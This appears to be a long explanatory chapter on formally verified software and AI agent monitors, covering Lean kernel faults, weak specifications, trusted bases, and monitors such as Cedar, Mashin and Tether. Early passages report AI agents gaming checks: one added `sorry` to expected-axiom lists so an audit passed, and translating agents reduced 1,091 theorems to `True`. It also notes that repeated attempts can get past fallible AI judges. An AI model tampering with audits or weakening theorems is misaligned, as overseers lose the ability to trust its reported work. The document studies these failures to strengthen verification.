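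In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested AI agents on 100 proofs about software. One agent succeeded on all 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 88 of its proofs relied solely on the standard axioms. The benchmark's existing code has gaps that new proofs can inherit.

An AI agent may also tamper with the audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports a case from a large project in which agents wrote Lean proofs. An automatic check kept failing because a proof was incomplete, so an agent added `sorry` to the lists of expected axioms. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and a later edit restored the lists and supplied the missing proof.

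Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that contains only the theorem's statement. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, then checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The definitions must match because changing one can change the theorem's meaning without changing its text. In Lwin's example, redefining "greatest element of a set" as "element of a set" makes a theorem much easier to prove.

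#### Compiled calculations

Some proofs need calculations that would take Lean's kernel months. Lean can run such a calculation as compiled code and add the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler and other software outside the kernel.

Tomar (2026), in *The Rank of 3 × 3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂ Is 23*, used this method to prove that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices requires 23 multiplications when the entries are 0 or 1 and arithmetic is modulo 2. Search programs examined every way to use only 22 and produced certificates that none works. Tomar wrote checkers for the certificates in Lean and proved each one sound, meaning that if the checker returns "true" for some data, the statement that the data certify is true. Running the checkers as compiled code added 4,381,047 axioms to the proof.

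The soundness theorems apply to the checkers as Lean defines them, but Lean finds the compiled version by name and doesn't check that it matches the definition. Tomar tested such a mismatch with a toy checker whose compiled library came from an earlier version of its definition. The outdated library gave a wrong answer, which Lean recorded as an axiom. This led to a proof of `False`, from which a user could have derived any statement.

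For the real proof, Tomar recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each compiled library and accepted a result only if the fingerprint matched the intended version. He also produced a second proof that depends only on the three standard axioms and in which the kernel does every calculation. The kernel is 100 to 1,000 times slower than compiled code, so he first had to find a mathematical argument that made the largest part of the search about ten times smaller. The second proof took about 530,000 processor-hours, compared with 478,000 for the first.

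#### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is also a program, and people and AI models found several faults in it during 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with the help of an OpenAI model. An attacker could use it to prove `False`, but only by running malicious code alongside the kernel, and comparator prevents that. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported a more serious fault, in which the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions. This one worked even against comparator. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more faults that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026).

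One fault shows how incompleteness can cause unsoundness. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes fails to detect that they are equal. To save time, the kernel treated A and C as equal without testing them if it had already found that A equals B and B equals C. The Lean Language Reference explains that the result for A and C could therefore depend on which comparisons came earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported that a carefully built input could exploit this inconsistency to prove `False`. The developers fixed the fault by storing only the result of each exact comparison.

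Faults outside the kernel can have a similar effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. A fault in a function that extracts part of a text string caused the error.

#### Independent kernels

One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the same fault. The July fault that worked against comparator, for example, did not exist in nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. But *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes a passage about a false proof that fooled both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel failed to check contained an expression that exploited a separate fault in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed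 that fault the week before, so the latest version was not vulnerable to this attack.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers against each other. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries and ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel classified all 247 correctly, but nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Another entry, lean4lean, accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones, so its errors were in completeness rather than soundness. These results cover only the proofs tested, so they don't prove that any checker is sound.

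Carneiro (2024) wrote the lean4lean checker in Lean itself, which made it possible to prove parts of it correct. Lean now also comes with two kernels that its manual describes as verified. A kernel still has to check those proofs, and every such proof assumes that Lean's logic is free of contradictions.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that the logic only has to be consistent for a proved safety theorem to be true. Suppose Lean's logic proved the spending-limit theorem but the theorem was false. Then some finite list of requests would break the limit. Lean could calculate what the gatekeeper does with that list and also prove the theorem false, so its logic would contradict itself. This argument works because every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps.

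### When an AI model is the verifier

An AI model used as a judge also accepts or rejects actions, so its soundness can be stated as "every action the model accepts is harmless." Nobody can currently prove such a statement. "Harmless" usually has no formal definition, and even where it does, nobody knows how to derive a guarantee for every input from the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's answer. Developers instead measure error rates on samples, as Anthropic did for its permission classifier.

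The difference matters most when an agent can keep trying. Repeated attempts will eventually get past a judge that sometimes makes mistakes, but a sound checker will reject every wrong proof, however many the agent submits.

Models are still useful for checking things that a formal checker can't, such as whether a theorem states what people meant. When Wang and colleagues translated CompCert into Lean, AI reviewers compared the new definitions and theorems with the originals. Their first audit found 1,091 theorems that the translating agents had reduced to `True`, a statement that needs no real proof. Lean had accepted these theorems because they were valid.

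The reviewers also missed two faulty definitions or statements, which were still there when agents began the proofs after 11 broad rounds of review. One theorem was false because it had lost two of its assumptions. The agents discovered this when they couldn't prove it and found a counterexample, which the kernel confirmed.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Until recently, cost was the main reason few companies proved anything about their software. Wang and colleagues report that the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and took about three person-years of work over five years.

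In 2026, one expert directing AI agents translated the verified core of CompCert's current version into Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list, using 83.5 billion tokens, mostly from rereading text. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and most of the others were about organizing the work. This effort is not directly comparable to the original one, because the agents could follow existing proofs that CompCert's original developers had to invent.

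New proofs have also become faster to produce. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers described how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify part of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, while Sergey supplied the new ideas. In another project, an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem applies only to data up to a set maximum size and doesn't show that compression makes files smaller.

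Small proofs can cost very little. An agent completed Lwin's 100 software proofs for $62 in total. In a separate test, an agent proved all 672 problems in a collection from a university mathematics competition for an average of $4.72 each.

Whole programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification, with 90 minutes for each project. The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current agents can probably do better.

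The remaining specifications often depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had failed to find. The equation `spent` = `paid` in the payments proof is such an invariant. Once the prover has found it, each case takes a line or two, but the cases can't be proved without it. Ye and colleagues found that completed projects usually relied on general results that the agent had proved once and used for several specifications.

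Agents that write both the program and the proof can also choose a program that is easy to verify. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved every specification. The new programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

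## How proved software still fails

A machine-checked proof shows that a model of a program meets a specification. The program can still fail if the specification allows behavior people would call a fault, if the code that runs differs from the model, or if something in the trusted base is faulty. The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the running system, such as the processor and the operating system.

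### Specifications that allow the wrong program

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification: no number in the output is larger than the number after it. The following program meets it:

```
to sort a list:
    return an empty list
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof is very short, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also relate the output to the input, and the obvious ways to do that can fail too. If the output must contain the same values as the input, a program given 3, 1, 3 can still return 1, 3. If the output must also have the same length, the program can return 1, 1, 3. The standard specification requires an ordered output in which each value appears exactly as often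 as in the input. For any list of whole numbers, only one output meets it.

A correct sorting program meets all four of these specifications, so proving that it meets them wouldn't show that the first three are too weak. The engineer has to test each specification on wrong outputs and check whether it rejects them.

The spending-limit theorem from the previous section is also too weak by itself, because a gatekeeper that refuses everything satisfies it. Category Labs, which develops a blockchain called Monad, had a milder version of this problem. Monad sets the order of transactions slightly before executing them, so a customer who had enough money for the fee when the order was set may have spent it by the time the transaction is executed. To prevent this, the system reserves some of the money in each account for fees and cancels most transactions that would spend the reserved money. The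 company proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. An internal review later found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which the theorem allowed. Category Labs concluded that it would have prevented this by also proving that the system cancels a transaction only if some future transaction might otherwise be unable to pay its fee.

Sometimes the property people want is too hard to state. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses a collection of proofs about "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. A critic showed that most of the proved programs go wrong on some texts. For example, a Hebrew letter with several marks takes up one place on the screen, but a program may count it as several characters and add too little padding. The proofs are valid,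 but they are about the number of characters the program counts, while people care about the width they see. That width is hard to state because it can depend on the font, and the core Unicode standard for digital text is 1,243 pages long.

A specification can also cover too few uses of a program. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, make this criticism of OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Many open-source libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes a fuzzer's random data to the library. In OSS-Verify, an AI agent proves that the compiled harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. The project applied this method to 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach.

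A harness typically makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and the agent can prove that the harness never crashes. But the read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is normal, so the fault would affect real programs even though the theorem about the harness is true.

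Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can turn their input into any permitted series of calls to a library, so that a theorem about the harness covers every program that uses the library properly. The harness has to exclude forbidden calls, such as reading before opening, because misusing the library would make it crash, and the theorem would then be false even for a correct library. The team has published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. The proofs are harder because they have to cover series of any length, as the induction for the payments gatekeeper did.

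### Theorems with impossible assumptions

A theorem of the form "if H, then P" is true whenever H is false. If H can never be true, the theorem is vacuous, which means that it holds but covers no cases. In this example, one engineer has written down the payments limit in cents and another has written it in dollars:

```
theorem within_limit (limit : Int)
    (h1 : limit = 100000)      -- the limit in cents
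    (h2 : limit = 1000)        -- the limit in dollars
    (requests : List Int) :
    (approveAll requests).paid ≤ limit := by omega
```

The gatekeeper function `approveAll` approves every request, but Lean still accepts the theorem. The theorem's assumptions require the same number to equal both 100,000 and 1,000. Lean's procedure for whole-number arithmetic, `omega`, detects this contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The command that lists a theorem's axioms shows nothing unusual, because the contradiction is in the theorem's own assumptions.

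Real contradictions are harder to notice because they may involve definitions in different files or follow only after several steps of reasoning. One defence is to also prove that at least one case meets all the assumptions. In this example, the engineer would have to supply a limit equal to both numbers and would discover the mistake.

A model checker can also pass a rule only because the situation it covers never arises in the model. The rule "after every payment over $500, a person receives a notice" holds if the agent in the model never makes such a payment, perhaps because of a modeling error. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that typically about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first checks of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the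 specification or the model of the environment.

An assumption can also be possible but false in practice. The original payments gatekeeper, which doesn't check for negative amounts, provably stays within the limit if every request is positive. That theorem is useful only if some other component rejects negative requests. Computer Things notes that people sometimes add assumptions just to make a proof easier, so anyone relying on a theorem needs to know what ensures that each assumption holds.

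### Code that differs from the model

The previous section's proof of the corrected payments gatekeeper uses integers with no largest value. Suppose a programmer writes the same checks in a language such as Java, with 32-bit signed integers, so that any sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. An attacker who controls the agent could then make these requests:

| Request, in cents | `spent + a` in 32 bits | Decision | Total paid |
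|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve | $0.01 |
| 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 | approve | $21,474,836.48 |
| 2,147,483,647 | −1 | approve | $42,949,672.95 |
| 100,001 | 100,000 | approve | $42,950,672.96 |

The first payment is necessary because the large request doesn't wrap when `spent` is 0, so the gatekeeper refuses it. After the fourth payment, `spent` is exactly at the limit, and another request for 2,147,483,647 starts the cycle again. The theorem in the previous section is still true, but it doesn't apply to this program because it was proved about a different one.

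The programmer can repair the code by changing the second check to `a <= limit - spent`. The invariant keeps `spent` between 0 and 100,000, so this subtraction never leaves the 32-bit range. An engineer could have found the fault by repeating the proof with 32-bit integers, because the step for approved requests would have failed. A solver that checked every sequence of two requests in 32-bit arithmetic would also have found it.

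Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that might contain it, usually calculated as (low + high) / 2. Joshua Bloch of Google reported in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) that this sum could overflow in Java's standard library if a list had more than about a billion entries. Bloch had based the code on a textbook version that came with a proof of correctness, and the fault went unnoticed for about nine years. Computer Things classes such cases as proofs of the wrong property, but adds that one could equally blame the assumption that integers never overflow.

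#### Two copies of the gatekeeper

Suppose the agent makes so many requests that the company starts a second copy of the gatekeeper on another server. Each copy keeps its own total, so the agent can spend 100,000 cents through each, or 200,000 in all, even though the theorem is true of each copy. The Lean model doesn't cover this case because `run` handles only one list of requests from one starting state.

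Storing a single total in a shared database doesn't solve the problem by itself. If both copies receive a request for 60,000 cents at nearly the same moment, both may read a total of 0, approve the payment and store 60,000. The account has then paid out 120,000 cents, while the database shows 60,000. The model's `step` function reads the total, decides and stores the new total in a single step, but in the running system a second request can arrive between these operations.

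The company could have the database lock the total until each copy has finished with it, so that the system behaves like the model. It could also change the model to allow requests to overlap and then try to prove the theorem again, which would reveal the fault. A simpler solution is to give each copy its own limit of 50,000. The same proof works for the smaller limit, and the two copies together can't approve more than 100,000. However, neither copy would approve a single payment of 60,000.

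#### A proved design with faulty code

An engineer spent four weeks in July 2025 proving in Rocq that the reserve design in Category Labs' Monad blockchain lets every accepted transaction pay its fee. Programmers then wrote the reserve check in C++, and their code contained a fault that the design did not have.

The fault came from Monad's use of parallel processing. Monad executes many transactions at once using provisional account balances, then confirms that the balances were good enough before making the results final. Another team had just changed the rules for this confirmation. Under the new rules, code that needed an exact balance had to record that fact, and the reserve check didn't. If several transactions ran in an unlucky order, the check could rely on an out-of-date balance. One computer in a test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The company repaired the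 fault long before the public launch, and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

The company also tested whether an AI model could find the fault. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials with the C++ code and the design document. It then received a formal specification of the function. When asked for a proof sketch, it produced an invalid one, but when asked for a counterexample, it found the fault. Category Labs reports that AI agents also sometimes spent days trying to prove other false statements, then found a counterexample almost immediately when asked for one.

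Some projects publish the known differences between the model and the system. The supplement to *PerMIT*, the defence for agents' long-term memory, lists ten "modeling deltas", along with the corrections its developers made to their specifications while writing the machine-checked proofs. Such a list can't include differences nobody has noticed, but it gives testers a good place to start.

### Faults in the trusted base

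If the payments gatekeeper were written in Lean and compiled, its trusted base would include Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime (the library that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program), as well as the operating system, the processor and the payment service. The previous section covered faults in proof checkers, but a fault in any of the other parts can also break the spending limit.

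*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude attacked lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and verified. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 files based on past attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other faults.

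One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that part. A ZIP file records the size of the data it contains, and the program tried to allocate that much memory without first comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

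The other fault was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean released up to then. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value a 64-bit number can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory next to them. The 32-bit gatekeeper had the same kind of mistake, but no proof about lean-zip could have detected this one, because every such proof assumes that the runtime works.

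The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is impressive, but the theorems may not be the main reason for it. The main theorem is about recovering the original data after compression, not about memory. Lean prevents many memory errors even when the programmer proves nothing, and Claude's assessment of the code also credited the language. The 105 million clean runs also don't put a statistical bound on failures in ordinary use, because the fuzzers chose inputs likely to cause crashes.

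### Earlier studies of verified software

Two older studies also found most of the faults outside the proved code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

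Yang and colleagues found faults in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. They found six wrong-code faults in CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the source program, which the proof did not then cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of that code, and the team then tested the newer version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. Every other compiler had faults in its middle stages, but the team found no such faults in CompCert's middle stages, which were verified.

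CompCert's model of the processor also had a fault. It left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't hold anything below −32,768. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected the result.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 faults through code review and testing. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. In one system, the proof assumed that the network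 would deliver each message at most once, but the code used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates. They found no faults in the protocols that the systems' designers had proved correct.

Neither study shows how often verified programs fail, because each covers only a few programs and testing can miss faults. They do suggest that testers should look first at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that concentrates on this boundary, and it can automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults they found.

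### Proving Signal's library from the machine code up

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof, about the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the compiled machine code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation.

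People and AI agents wrote specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed all of them. The team also defined in Lean what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how a program interacts with the Linux operating system. Other agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

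According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. The project took four weeks.

The theorems cover several kinds of protection. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals a device's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that after a temporary break-in, later messages become secret again. Authentication ensures that a message comes from its stated sender.

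The roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. A mistake in those lines could make the kernel accept a theorem that doesn't mean what people think it means.

#### What working on machine code removes

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly and the prover's model of the programming language gives every statement the same meaning as the compiler does. Csmith's results show that compilers do make mistakes. A proof about the machine code doesn't depend on the compiler or on that model of the language. If the compiler had introduced a fault that broke one of the security properties, the agents could not have proved the theorem.

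The proof depends on the description of the processor's instructions and the operating system. OSS-Verify also works on machine code. According to Lim and colleagues, its trusted base consists of the specification, the models of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, and the computer the checker runs on, and does not include the C compiler.

Processor instructions are simpler than most programming languages, and many projects can use and test the same description of them. But a proof about machine code covers only one compiled program. If a developer changes a line or installs a newer compiler, the machine code changes and someone has to check or repair the proof. In OSS-Verify, for example, the agent has to prove a new specification whenever it repairs a library.

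#### What the Signal proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure, for example that nobody can recover a secret key from the matching public one. If someone could, the theorem would still be true, but messages might no longer be secret. The assumptions also vary between theorems. As EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains, the more detailed analysis of the protocol covers attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the initial handshake, in which two devices agree on a shared secret. That proof is symbolic, meaning that it treats cryptographic operations as perfect and covers only how an attacker could combine them.

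The machine code came from a small command-line program linked to libsignal, which sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proof doesn't cover all of libsignal, and it excludes key generation. If the key generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could read messages without contradicting any of the theorems. Nor would the proof detect code elsewhere in an app that copied messages before encrypting them, as Tom's Hardware points out. (A later section discusses a dispute over what the makers of libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, could claim.)

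To check that the specifications were strong enough, the team restored two bugs that Signal had fixed years before. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is the same kind of check as trying a sorting specification on wrong outputs, and it shows that these theorems aren't vacuous. But two bugs are a small sample. Specifications that detect only half of all such bugs would still detect both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

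The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Now that AI agents can write millions of lines of proof in a month, specification mistakes are likely to cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Whether a running program can be proved correct

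People doubted that proofs could make software reliable long before AI could write such proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They argued that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust because nobody would read such long, dull proofs.

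Proof checkers resolve part of this objection. Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines about Signal, because a small program checks every step. But that program can't check whether a specification describes what people want, so the objection still applies to the 26,000 trusted lines. People still have to read those lines, which become more trustworthy as more people examine and reuse them.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a deeper objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a physical machine:

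1. A proof makes its conclusion only as certain as the premises it starts from.
2. People can define an abstract machine however they like. If the definition says that an instruction adds two numbers, then on that machine it does.
3. A physical machine is different. The claim that its circuits will add two numbers correctly is about cause and effect. People can support it with observations, but observations never make it certain.
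4. What a program does when it runs depends on a physical machine.
5. Therefore, a proof can't make it certain that a running program will behave correctly.

Fetzer concluded that it was "not even a theoretical possibility" for verification to be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. His article caused an angry dispute. Ten computer scientists called the article irresponsible and dangerous in a letter to the journal that published it.

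The best reply is that the conclusion is true but does not make verification useless. A proof about a program shows that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes. Engineers test whether the machine does behave that way. They routinely use mathematics like this. A calculation that a bridge will carry a certain load depends on the strength of its steel, which they measure by testing samples. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise likewise treated the dispute as part of the general question of how mathematics applies to physical things.

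Fetzer could rightly answer that testing the model has all the limits of testing the program, since no finite set of tests can show that a processor always adds correctly. But the proof changes what people have to test. Instead of considering every possible series of requests, someone who wants to trust the payments gatekeeper has to establish that the processor adds and compares numbers correctly, that the database stores them, and that only one copy of the gatekeeper is running. Manufacturers have already tested the arithmetic extensively, and every other program on the same processor tests it again.

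How much a proof helps therefore depends on how well people understand its assumptions. Fetzer's objection matters little for the addition of two integers, but much more for networks, payment services and other software that may change without notice. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their faults where proved software meets such systems.

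## Agent monitors that are partly proved and partly tested

Developers of agent monitors often prove theorems about the small part that decides whether to allow an action, then test the parts that connect it to the agent and its tools. The deciding part may have only a few hundred lines of code, so a proof is practical. The operating system, the network and the tools are far larger, and they change often.

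### Comparing a model with the running code

In differential testing, a tester runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Csmith, from the previous section, does this with compilers. The developers of a monitor can use the same method to compare a model they have proved correct with the code that customers run. The model calculates the right answer for each input, so the tester doesn't have to.

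For the payments gatekeeper, the model would be the Lean function `run`, and the production code might be the Java version with 32-bit totals. The tester gives both the same series of requests and compares the running totals. A request for 1 cent followed by one for 2,147,483,647 cents exposes the overflow, because only the Java version approves the second request.

The test's chance of finding this series depends on how it generates inputs. If it picks each request uniformly at random from all signed 32-bit numbers, about one pair of requests in 3.7 billion exposes the fault. If it picks instead from 0, 1, −1, 99,999, 100,000, 100,001 and the largest and smallest signed 32-bit numbers, about one pair in 21 does.

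### Cedar

AWS developed Cedar, the policy language behind its agent gateway, with this method. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the model in Lean, 5,714 for the proofs about it, and 15,693 for the production code. The production code is written in Rust and includes a parser, which the model leaves out.

The team could have proved everything in Lean and run the compiled result, but few programmers know Lean, and faults in the generated code would have been hard to trace. Proving the Rust code directly was also impractical because the tools available at the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

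The team proved seven properties of the model, all of which concern Cedar's engine rather than any customer's policy. Three describe how Cedar combines rules, for example that it refuses any request that no rule permits. Others are that the order of the rules never affects the decision and that every evaluation finishes. The hardest proof was about the validator, which checks a policy before use. It showed that evaluating a policy the validator has accepted never causes a type error, such as trying to compare two users as if they were numbers.

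Every day, AWS tests each part of the Rust code for six hours, usually with millions of random inputs. Where a part has a model, the tests compare the code with it. The parser has no model, so the team writes a random policy out as text, reads it back in and checks that nothing has changed.

| How the team found the bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove theorems about the validator | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust authorizer with the Lean model | 6 |
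| Comparing the Rust validator with the Lean model | 4 |
| Writing policies out and reading them back | 8 |
| Checking that validated policies cause no type errors | 3 |

A disagreement between the two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the Lean model had wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the programs measured text length differently, each using one of several reasonable methods. The team removed the text-length feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

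Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One could make the validator run forever. The team found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes, and random tests were very unlikely to produce the rare inputs that trigger it. Another affected the Rust code for `in`, which Cedar policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. Comparing the code with the model could have exposed this bug, but the tests never generated an input on which the two differed.

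The tests ran every line of code, but in a typical run 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false", and these tested very little. The team added a generator of more complicated expressions, which reduced that share to 9.7%.

These figures date from 2024, before AWS used Cedar in AgentCore, its platform for agents. When an agent requests a list of tools in AgentCore, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always deny. The theorems about the engine still apply, but they don't prevent customers from writing rules that conflict. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, so Gold customers get no refunds. AWS's solver-based analysis can detect such conflicts before the policy takes effect.

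### A fault on the 188th input

A smaller project shows more directly what a differential test adds to a proof. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs about Mashin, a system that runs AI workflows. A program in Mashin can't act directly. It issues instructions, such as "call this model" or "run this command", and the system checks each one before carrying it out. The main theorem is that every program run this way satisfies `gov_safe`, the property that a program affects the outside world only after a check.

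`gov_safe` is weaker than its name suggests, because it relies on a flag that the first check switches on and nothing switches off. A program that made one check, ignored the result and then took any action without further checks would also satisfy it. McCann's model does check every instruction, and a separate theorem shows that a refused instruction has no outside effect.

These theorems are about a model in Rocq, but the real system runs on other software. To connect them, McCann translated the Rocq specification into a 148-line reference interpreter and compared its decisions with those of the running system. The 188th random input was an instruction to run a command, which the specification allowed but the running system refused. One part of the system called the necessary permission `compute.exec`, but the system's list of permissions had only `compute.code.execute`. More proofs about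 the model would not have exposed this fault, because the mismatch was only in the running system. The fault caused a false positive, so it let nothing harmful through.

After the repair, McCann tested seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each and found no disagreement in more than 70,000 sequences of instructions. One property directly compares the two programs by requiring them to agree on what to allow, but another requires only that a higher trust level never removes a permission.

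McCann is also inconsistent about what the tests covered. Most of the paper describes a comparison with the running system, but McCann lists as a limitation that the tests compare the Rocq model with the reference interpreter and not with the running system directly. The permission fault was in the running system's own list, so the tests must have involved at least part of that system. If the later tests used only the reference interpreter, they show that McCann translated the specification faithfully but provide little evidence about the software that customers use.

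### How Tether turns a command into a decision

Cedar and Mashin receive actions in a form that specifies the requested operation. But coding agents often have a tool that runs any shell command, and the text of a command may show very little about what it will do. For example, `python build.py` could compile a program or upload a customer database. Tether therefore bases its decisions on what a command does when it runs. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities presented it in November 2026.

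Sistla and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so that changes don't reach the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or send data, for example. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. A component called Isolate translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
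3. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the security labels on files.
4. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards a held network request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far.

In the earlier example, an agent copies a company's server inventory into a harmless report. At the start, the inventory, `servers.csv`, has the label Sensitive and `report.txt` has the label Public.

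| Command | System calls | Abstract action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Allow, because the report is Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | `openat`, `read`, `write` | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Allow, and change the report's label to Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | The same as for the first upload | The same as for the first upload | Refuse, because the report is Sensitive |

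The monitor's state has three parts: a label T for everything the agent has seen, the agent's privilege level, and a label σ(r) for each file r. The confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in increasing order. The symbol ⊔ means the higher of two labels. Leaving out the part of the `copy` rule that depends on the destination folder, three of the update rules are:

- `read(r)`: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)
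- `write(r)`: σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T
- `copy(s, d)`: σ(d) becomes σ(s)

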